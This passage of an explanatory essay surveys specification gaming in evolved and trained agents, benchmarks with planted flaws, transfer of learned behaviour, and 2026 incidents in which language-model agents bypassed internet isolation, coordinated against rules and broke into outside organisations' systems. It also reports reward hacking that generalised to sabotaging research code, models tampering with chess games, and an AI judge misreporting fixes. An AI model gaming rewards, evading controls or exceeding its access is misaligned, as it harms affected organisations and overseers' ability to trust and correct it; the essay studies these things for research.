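Random inputs were not enough because an organism that performed a task only some of the time could skip it during a test and still benefit from it later. If an organism performs the task with probability p, the chance that it passes one test and then benefits on a given later occasion is (1 − p) × p, which is greatest when p is one half. Ten independent tests would catch nearly all organisms with p at one half, since only one in 1,024 would pass them all. But an organism that performed the task 5% of the time would still pass all ten about 60% of the time. More testing therefore pushes the population towards smaller hidden advantages without removing them. Tracking lineages left no separate test to recognise or pass by luck, because the system measured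 replication in the population itself.

The repair ended one kind of innovation, as Ofria intended, but it still allowed the organisms to become more robust, which was the kind of innovation he wanted to study.

### Repairs that led to the next exploit

Peter Krcah, who extended Sims's work on a different simulator, wanted creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then took the block that started closest to the ground and scored creatures by how high it rose. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. They consisted of a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. At the start they kicked the pole's foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung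 the foot high into the air.

Both measures could reward a creature just for being tall. Sims had instead used the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment, which a creature can raise only by getting its whole body off the ground.

William Punch worked with physicists to search for a new arrangement of carbon atoms with very low energy, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which had low energy in the model but is physically impossible. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next results, which also had very low energies, violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

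Cheney and colleagues needed several changes at once to repair a simulator of soft robots built from small cubes called cells. The simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these robots were more stable. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their time steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how time steps were calculated. The same system also produced robots that crawled like inchworms and some that seemed to gallop.

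### When a repair redirects invention

Many repairs had the result their designers wanted. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physics. NERO's robots learned to walk around walls once they could no longer walk up them. Ellefsen and colleagues solved their problem by presenting the food in random order. GenProg eventually produced working programs after its users changed the fitness function or banned certain actions.

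The most successful repairs removed the source of the undeserved reward. To stop creatures from profiting by falling, Sims ran the simulator with friction and muscles switched off until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began timing. A creature could still somersault if it supplied the energy itself. A ban on somersaults would have excluded more behaviour and left other ways to profit from falling. By contrast, Krcah's new measure still rewarded height, and what Ofria's randomised test measured could still differ from what happened afterwards.

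Removing the source of an exploit may not be enough if similar faults remain. The patch to the carbon model stopped atoms from sharing a point, but the model had another weakness that was easy to find. The search must also be able to find the intended solution. A robot that learns to wiggle up a wall can probably learn to walk around it, whereas nobody knew whether the new carbon structure existed. Selection favours whichever high-scoring solution turns up first, so a repair works best when the intended solution is the next easiest to find.

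In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the earlier collection of anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the score if it rewards the wrong thing. If the environment allows too much, they recommend fixing its bugs or writing down the constraint that everyone had taken for granted. They admit that the boundary between these two faults is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

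In the foraging game, suppose an agent earns points by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same berry. The designer could rule that an agent earns nothing for a berry it has put down itself, but two agents could get around this by picking up each other's dropped berries. If instead each berry gives points only the first time any agent picks it up, neither trick works. Agents can still move berries to bait a guard or leave food for a trading partner.

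Work with language models supports the distinction between patching a single exploit and removing its cause. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that looked for loopholes in simulated social rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while the system kept adding patches. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100, scores in most of the five environments peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many patches addressed the wording of a rule, and the models complied with the new wording while using the same trick. Continual patching can therefore keep producing new exploits, which an observer who counts only novelty might mistake for healthy innovation.

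A designer also has to check that a repair works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an AI judge reported that seven exploitable programming tasks had been repaired. When the researchers ran the old exploits against the new tests, only one repair held. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests looking for simulator bugs by checking whether a hand-written policy can reproduce behaviour that should be impossible. It also recommends recording real measures of success separately from the reward.

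Training a robot directly on its own hardware removes simulation errors, which *The Open Ant* (2026) cites as an advantage. But random exploration can damage a real robot, and a badly chosen score can still reward the wrong behavior. For example, a real creature rewarded for speed over ten seconds could fall over.

### What a constraint costs

Even successful repairs can block innovation. Cheney's higher minimum size ruled out every very small robot, including any that might have moved without exploiting the ground. Preventing box surfing would have removed two of the six stages of hide-and-seek, whereas the boundary penalty only delayed the hiders' trap.

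A constraint can also prompt an invention. In one of the anecdotes, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and they expected the arm only to push a small box around the table. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to many places.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen accidentally came close to measuring how much a constraint hinders evolution. They were evolving networks to move a robot arm to a target. After a change to the simulator, a bug disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution took five times as many generations. The networks learned to turn the elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which swung the whole robot round. The constraint slowed the search and changed the solution, but evolution still found one. Because they tested only one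 task, the comparison cannot show whether losing the motor reduced the variety of solutions.

The clearest recent evidence on whether repairs make agents less competent comes from language-model agents that use software tools. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tightening the environment reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed about 83% of their tasks either way. Protecting the evaluation from the agents helped most, followed by limiting their access to files. Closing loopholes therefore need not make agents less competent, but it could still make them less inventive, since an agent can complete as many tasks as before with fewer kinds of solution.

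### How common are exploits?

The anecdotes show what can happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of those stories co-authors. An experiment in which nothing odd happened would not have been included, and a repair that worked at once makes a less interesting story than one that kept failing. The collection therefore probably exaggerates how often repairs lead to new exploits. There may also be an opposite bias, because researchers can't submit exploits they never noticed. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them.

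The sequel has similar limits. Dharna and colleagues chose its 26 anecdotes because they were striking. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so most of the cases arose in ordinary research.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to measure directly how often agents hack their rewards. They trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, grid worlds and simulated robots. Experts examined 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% for the simulated robots.

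In 89.7% of the cases, which fall into three categories, the agents exploited a reward or drifted from the objective behind it. The remaining 10.3% include both exploits of bugs in the environment and direct interference with the reward, so bugs account for at most about 2% of all episodes. If that is typical, designers should expect flaws in the scoring to cause trouble much more often than bugs in the program.

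The figures need some caution, partly because Shihab and colleagues built three of the environments to provoke hacking, which raises the overall rate. They also describe the 2,156 episodes in one place as free of hacking, which contradicts the 21.3%. For the other 13,091 episodes they relied on their own automatic detectors, and they treat those results as exploratory because this in effect uses the detectors to check themselves. Their best combination of countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%, under conditions they consider favourable.

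Their controlled experiments are more informative about causes. In 600 runs, they varied how often agents received rewards, how complex the reward was and how closely it matched the true objective. The closeness of the match had the largest effect, and hacking was 31.2% lower under a close match than under a poor one. This fits the anecdotes in which a better score redirected evolution towards the intended behaviour.

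### Planting a known flaw

Nobody can be sure how many flaws a natural game contains or whether an agent has used one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves. They gave the players of 21 text games access to a simulated file system and hid opportunities to cheat in it. A program recorded every use of one.

In single-player games, a file might hold the answer, or the source code might reveal a deliberate bug. In this version of Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, the program filled in guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs, the program allowed the illegal move of placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Two-player games had one file that revealed the opponent's instructions and another that let the player add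 text to what the opponent saw.

Twelve language models played series of three games. The table shows the share of series in which a model used the planted flaw at least once.

| Planted flaw | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Adding text to the opponent's view | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

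The overall average was 17.2%. In further tests, models generally cheated more when the game was harder, for example when they had two guesses at Wordle instead of six. They cheated less when the answer was harder to find. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Once a model had used a flaw, it almost always did so again in later games, so the repeats were unlikely to be accidental.

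Some of the first uses may still have been innocent, because the program counted a model as cheating as soon as it opened the file with the answer. Roth and colleagues concede that a model might do so out of curiosity. These models also differ from the agents in Q\*bert or Avida because they could read the game's code and already knew how to program. The rates therefore measure how readily a model uses a flaw it can look up, not how soon a population would find one through blind variation.

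*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, warns against pooling such rates. The 21.3% from trained agents and the 17.2% from language models are close, but one counts episodes and the other counts series of games, and the players had different opportunities. The review recommends that researchers report what they counted, the number of independent runs, whether agents could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

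### Runs with and without the flaw

Roth and colleagues also report how often models won without cheating, but this doesn't show how they would play if the flaw did not exist. Models cheated more in harder games, so the games in which they did not cheat were probably easier. A proper comparison needs populations that learn or evolve in the same game with and without the flaw.

The foraging game could supply one. A researcher would start many identical populations and divide them into four groups:

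- The first group never has the flaw at column 10.
- The second has it throughout.
- The third has it until halfway through the run, when the researcher adds the missing check at the edge of the grid.
- The fourth has it until halfway, when the researcher instead bans agents from the easternmost column.

If the populations with the added check then invented permitted behaviours as fast as those that never had the flaw, the repair would have redirected invention with little lasting harm to it. If they found another exploit sooner than the unflawed populations did, their experience with the first flaw would have made the next one easier to find. The ban on a whole column would show how much more a broad repair hinders invention than a narrow one. The ban might do very little harm if foragers had no other use for that column.

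The researcher would have to count permitted inventions and exploits separately, since a single novelty score would mix them. Agents might also find flaws that nobody had planted, but every group would have these flaws, so they would not spoil the comparison.

Such an experiment would need many runs. The agent seems to have found the blinking platforms in only one of the three Q\*bert runs. If a flaw turns up in one run in three, a researcher who makes three runs still has a 30% chance of never seeing it. If it turns up in one run in 100, the researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Most of the experiments behind the anecdotes had far fewer runs, and finding no flaw in a few runs is weak evidence that a game has none left.

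## Does behaviour learned in a game carry beyond it?

An exploit that works in only one game can ruin an experiment, but it harms nobody outside the laboratory. How much agents' exploits matter to other people depends on which of three things carry over when the agents, or their actions, leave the game.

| What carries over | Example from the foraging game | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A skill | An agent that has learned to search the grid for berries learns to search a warehouse sooner than a beginner would | What the two tasks have in common |
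| A habit of exploiting gaps | An agent that earned points by picking up and dropping the same berry looks for a similar trick when it has to deliver parcels | How the agent generalises from past rewards |
| An effect on outside systems | An agent puts berries down past the edge of the grid, and a file on the host disappears | What the agent's actions are connected to |

Any of these can occur without the others. The broken GenProg program that deleted files on its host, for example, had no skill that would have worked elsewhere. An agent could also play a hundred unfamiliar games well and never affect anything outside them.

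### A circuit that fitted one chip

Evolved solutions can depend heavily on where they evolved. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex gave the best-known example in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite, restricted the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and tested every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation.

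Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the incoming waves. Thompson provided none, and evolution found a solution that used fewer than half of the cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. It apparently relied on physical effects that the chip's digital description leaves out.

The circuit therefore worked reliably only within the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the laboratory had reached during the experiment, and it was unreliable on another chip of the same model. Moving it to another corner of the same chip also made it perform worse, although about 100 more generations of evolution restored its performance. Thompson later evolved circuits that tolerated such changes better by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

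Many exploits in games depend on their surroundings in the same way. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited errors in one method of calculation, and box surfing needs a simulator in which agents can push themselves along without touching the ground. Neither trick would work in a real pool or a real room. But a solution that fails in a new environment may still be a good starting point for learning there, and a population that evolves in varied conditions may produce solutions that work in more environments.

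### Testing the hide-and-seek agents on other tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether their hide-and-seek agents' skills would transfer to five tasks they designed with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as the original game. For each task, they replaced the last layer of the trained network and trained it further. They compared the results with those of a network that started from random weights and one that had trained in the same simulator with a reward for reaching situations it had rarely met before, a simple form of artificial curiosity.

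| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both baselines |
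| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the random start, reached slightly later |

Object counting worked a little differently. The researchers froze the network and trained only a small addition that read the answer from its memory.

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had built forts in millions of games, yet the experience gave them no advantage when they had to build a shelter around something else. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled with one another and with the situations where the agents learned them. If so, the networks could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects and places, but not the building skill itself.

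A second test supports that reading. Baker and colleagues trained a copy of the network from each of the six stages on the five tasks. On lock and return, which requires memory and navigation, copies from later stages always did better, and the last beat the first by 20%. On the two building tasks, the copy from the first stage, when agents only ran and chased, did about as well as copies that had already learned to use boxes and ramps. The first-stage copy was the best at counting objects, an ability the agents later lost.

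So the sequence of inventions that made the experiment famous did little to help the agents with other building tasks, even in the same simulator with the same boxes. The experiment is small, with three runs for most tasks, and dates from 2019. But it is one of the few direct tests of whether behaviour that agents invented through competition is useful elsewhere.

### Training on millions of tasks

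One possible reason for the weak transfer is that the agents had played only one game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes an attempt to remove that limit. In XLand, a simulated world of coloured blocks, ramps and simple shapes, a task combines a game, a landscape and a set of other players. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube, or to see an opponent without being seen. A program generated the tasks and chose those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. A population of agents trained on them, and each generation learned partly from the one before.

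By the fifth generation, DeepMind's agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes. Each agent in that generation had trained for 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. DeepMind then tested them on games kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in every automatically generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person. They also adapted to a complex new task after 30 minutes of extra training, while agents trained from scratch could not learn such tasks at all.

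The XLand agents transferred what they had learned much better than the hide-and-seek agents did, and varied training seems to be the reason, as it was with Thompson's later circuits. But although the test games were new, the shapes, the physics and the agents' bodies were the same as in training. Success in these games is little evidence that the agents could play a game with different controls, let alone do a task outside a simulator.

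In unfamiliar situations, the agents often moved things about until they reached a state that gave a reward, and then stopped. This is a useful general method for an agent that doesn't know the solution, but it would work equally well for finding a gap in the rules to exploit, because the agent has no reason to prefer the intended way of earning the reward. DeepMind measured reward on the new games, and a high reward alone cannot show whether an agent earned it as the designer intended.

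### Game-playing agents in 2025 and 2026

XLand agents started training with random network weights. The leading game-playing agents now start with a model already trained on text, images or video, and they can play commercial games they were not trained on.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built on its language model, Gemini. The agent sees the screen and acts through a simulated keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks in the same games. The team tested it on two games kept out of training: Minecraft, which people have written about extensively, and ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for its predecessor.

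For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The team concludes that the agent's first performance in a new game is approaching a newcomer's. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly. People also improved after two or three tasks.

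This ability required game training as well as knowledge of the world. Without game training, the small Gemini model on which SIMA 2 is based completed 3.2% of the tasks in the games used for training, and a larger one completed 7.0%. Game training also lowered the model's score by 8% on a coding test, 15% on competition mathematics and about 20% on difficult science questions, relative to the original model. A loss of a fifth is considerable, especially since the training data included ordinary text and images to prevent it, though the SIMA Team calls the regression minor. Learning in games can thus change an agent's performance on unrelated tasks, sometimes for the worse.

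SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on these scores. At first, it reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same model scored both the practice and the final results, so some of the gain could come from behaviour that that model scores too highly. But the trained agent also got much further through the game's sequence of technologies and built a shelter within an hour, which is harder to attribute to generous scoring.

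In a final experiment on transfer between worlds, the agent practised finding things in city scenes generated by Genie 3. Afterwards, it did better on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

Other groups report similar progress. *Lumine* (2025) presents an agent that, without further training, completed a 100-minute mission in one unfamiliar game and the five-hour first chapter of another. Its successor, introduced this December in *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, then the story of the game's expansion, which it had never seen. An expansion shares its controls and much of its world with the original, so this required less transfer than a new game would. The agent also made hours of progress in games it had never seen. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer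 the main obstacle, and that the remaining failures come mostly from problems with memory and with learning during play.

Skills do carry from game to game, which was still in doubt in 2019. But these agents learned largely from recorded play and from their underlying models' earlier training, rather than by inventing behaviour as they competed in a population. Their success therefore does not show that a strategy such as box surfing would transfer if a competing population discovered it.

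### Working out the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests something closer to invention. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than they did.

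Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best language models scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 100% with a special set-up.

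How well a model plays an unfamiliar game depends a great deal on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when this software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues changed more, using software that has a model write down the rules of the unknown game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games with this method, without retraining.

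An agent that works this way does not need to have practised a similar game, because it has a general method for discovering how a system behaves. If it records the rules accurately, it will also record the bugs, since the program it writes has to predict what the game does, not what the designer meant it to do. The score does not measure whether the agent then uses those bugs.

### What changes with language-model agents

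The small network that found the blinking platforms in Q\*bert could only work a joystick. An Atari joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and one button, so the player has at most 18 actions at each step and about 10²⁵¹ possible sequences over 200 steps. An agent that can type a single 20-character command into the host computer, using 95 printable characters, has only about 4 × 10³⁹ possible commands. But a joystick sequence can affect only what the game program does in response, while a typed command can delete a file or contact another machine if the operating system permits it.

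The number of things an agent can do is therefore a poor guide to what it can affect. The agent with a command line can reach the host without exploiting a fault. A joystick player could also reach it, but only through a fault in the game program, as the forager did in column 10. The player would have to stumble on the fault, and selection would have to favour some intermediate step.

The two systems also differ in what they have learned. The Q\*bert network had learned only about coloured shapes on a screen, so a habit it formed in the game had no other tasks to carry over to. A language model has learned from its training text about software, common bugs and how people grade programs. When reinforcement learning rewards such a model for a trick in a game, it adjusts the same parameters that the model uses to write code or handle someone's email. A habit of exploiting gaps could plausibly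 spread to those tasks, though this doesn't show that it will.

Language-model agents also tend to need their tools. The models in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues have to run the programs they write, and an agent that works on a company's accounts has to open them. In 2025, researchers found that reasoning models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it.

An agent can have broad knowledge but few ways to act on it. The language model in Digital Red Queen had broad knowledge of programming, but its warriors could act only inside the memory of a simulated machine. SIMA 2 is an intermediate case. Its key presses and mouse movements can do very little while they control a Viking, but they could do almost anything a user could if they reached the desktop behind the game. The SIMA Team suggests that an agent of this kind might one day control a robot through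 a keyboard and mouse. To know what such an agent can affect, a designer has to check what its keyboard and mouse are connected to at all times, including when the game crashes.

### The disclosures of 2026

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their language-model agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The agents had been given the task of breaking into something, and their behaviour did not arise from evolution in a game. The cases are still evidence of what agents with knowledge and tools can affect.

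OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the more serious case. Its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to communicate, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. Some recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products.

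Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of case, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic found six such runs when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a mock network to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the tests. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape, and the models mistook much of what they encountered for part of the exercise.

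The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it but reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The newest stopped once it had concluded that a target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

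In December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Anthropic's case shows that an agent can do harm without carrying any habit out of a game. The models did largely what the exercise had taught them to do, but on a network that was not closed. The same runs on a closed network would have produced ordinary test results. Better judgment by the models would have helped, and so would checking the connection before the tests began. In OpenAI's case there was a barrier, but the agents found a way through it, so its strength mattered as well as its presence.

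### Does practice at exploiting gaps create a habit?

OpenAI's account also gives some evidence that habits learned in training may carry over. Looking for answers online instead of solving the tasks was a main cause of the incident. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI writes that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. It also believes that the forbidden communication began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents were allowed to work together.

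These explanations are plausible, but the incident cannot confirm them, because several other causes were present at the same time:

- The test asked the agents to exploit software, so a model with no history of cheating might have tried similar things.
- Many tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.
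- The agents that did most of the damage had an unusually large amount of reasoning to spend, and they rarely gave up.
- Instructions and surrounding software had a strong effect. With the set-up of the public product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure in a later test could fall more than a hundredfold.

To separate a trained habit from these other causes, one would need a second model that had the same training without the rewarded cheating.

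Experiments on programming tasks come closer to answering this question. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. For example, it cooperated with people who had harmful aims and tried to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated on them, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

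That last result matters for games, where finding an unexpected way to win is often welcome. It suggests that the model carries over what it learns about whether it is breaking a rule, rather than the trick itself. If so, telling agents that anything the program allows is fair play might produce inventive exploits inside the game without encouraging misconduct outside it. Forbidding exploits but accidentally rewarding them might encourage that misconduct. However, these were coding tasks, and the effect may not be the same in a foraging game or hide-and-seek.

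### A test that could settle the question

A direct test would train copies of one model in games and then observe them elsewhere. The games could contain planted flaws like those that Roth and colleagues used, so that a program could record every exploit. The researcher would divide the copies into five groups:

1. One group trains in games with flaws that earn extra reward.
2. Another trains in the same games after someone has removed the flaws.
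3. A third has the flaws and the extra reward, and its instructions state that using them is allowed.
4. A fourth has the flaws, but exploiting them earns nothing.
5. The last group gets no game training.

Afterwards all the copies would do other work in a sealed environment. Some tests would be new games with new flaws. Others would be office or programming tasks in which an agent could cheat by reading an answer file, changing a test or using a permission it did not need for the job. Some instructions would forbid the shortcut, and others would not mention it. The environment would not be connected to any real system, so an agent that overstepped its limits would damage only a copy of one.

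The researcher would have to measure ability and conduct separately. A model that has practised on flawed games may have carried over only a better ability to notice flaws, which could be useful to a security team. Asking each copy to list the weaknesses it can find would measure that ability. If the copies that practised on flawed games had also formed a habit of exploiting flaws, they would be more ready than the others to use a weakness that all the groups can find equally well.

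If the first group cheated more than the second on office tasks, training in exploitable games would have changed behaviour outside games, and the sceptics about safety would have a strong case for repairing even harmless exploits. If the first group cheated more only in new games, the habit would be real but narrow. If the two groups did not differ anywhere, designers could concentrate on what the agents' actions are connected to. The third group would show whether permission makes the difference, as it seemed to in the coding experiment.

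The same test on small networks that control a joystick would probably find no habit that carries beyond closely related games, since such a network cannot take part in an office task. For evolving populations, the researcher would also need to compare selection with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because a population may contain several kinds of agent, a cheating minority might not show up in an average.

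The number of trials needed is a practical difficulty. Suppose copies without the exploit training cheat in 5% of the office tasks and copies with it cheat in 10%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 430 independent trials in each group. Trials of the same trained copy are not fully independent, so the researcher would also have to repeat the training several times. Rare behaviour requires far more trials. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a researcher would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a few hundred runs would almost certainly show none.
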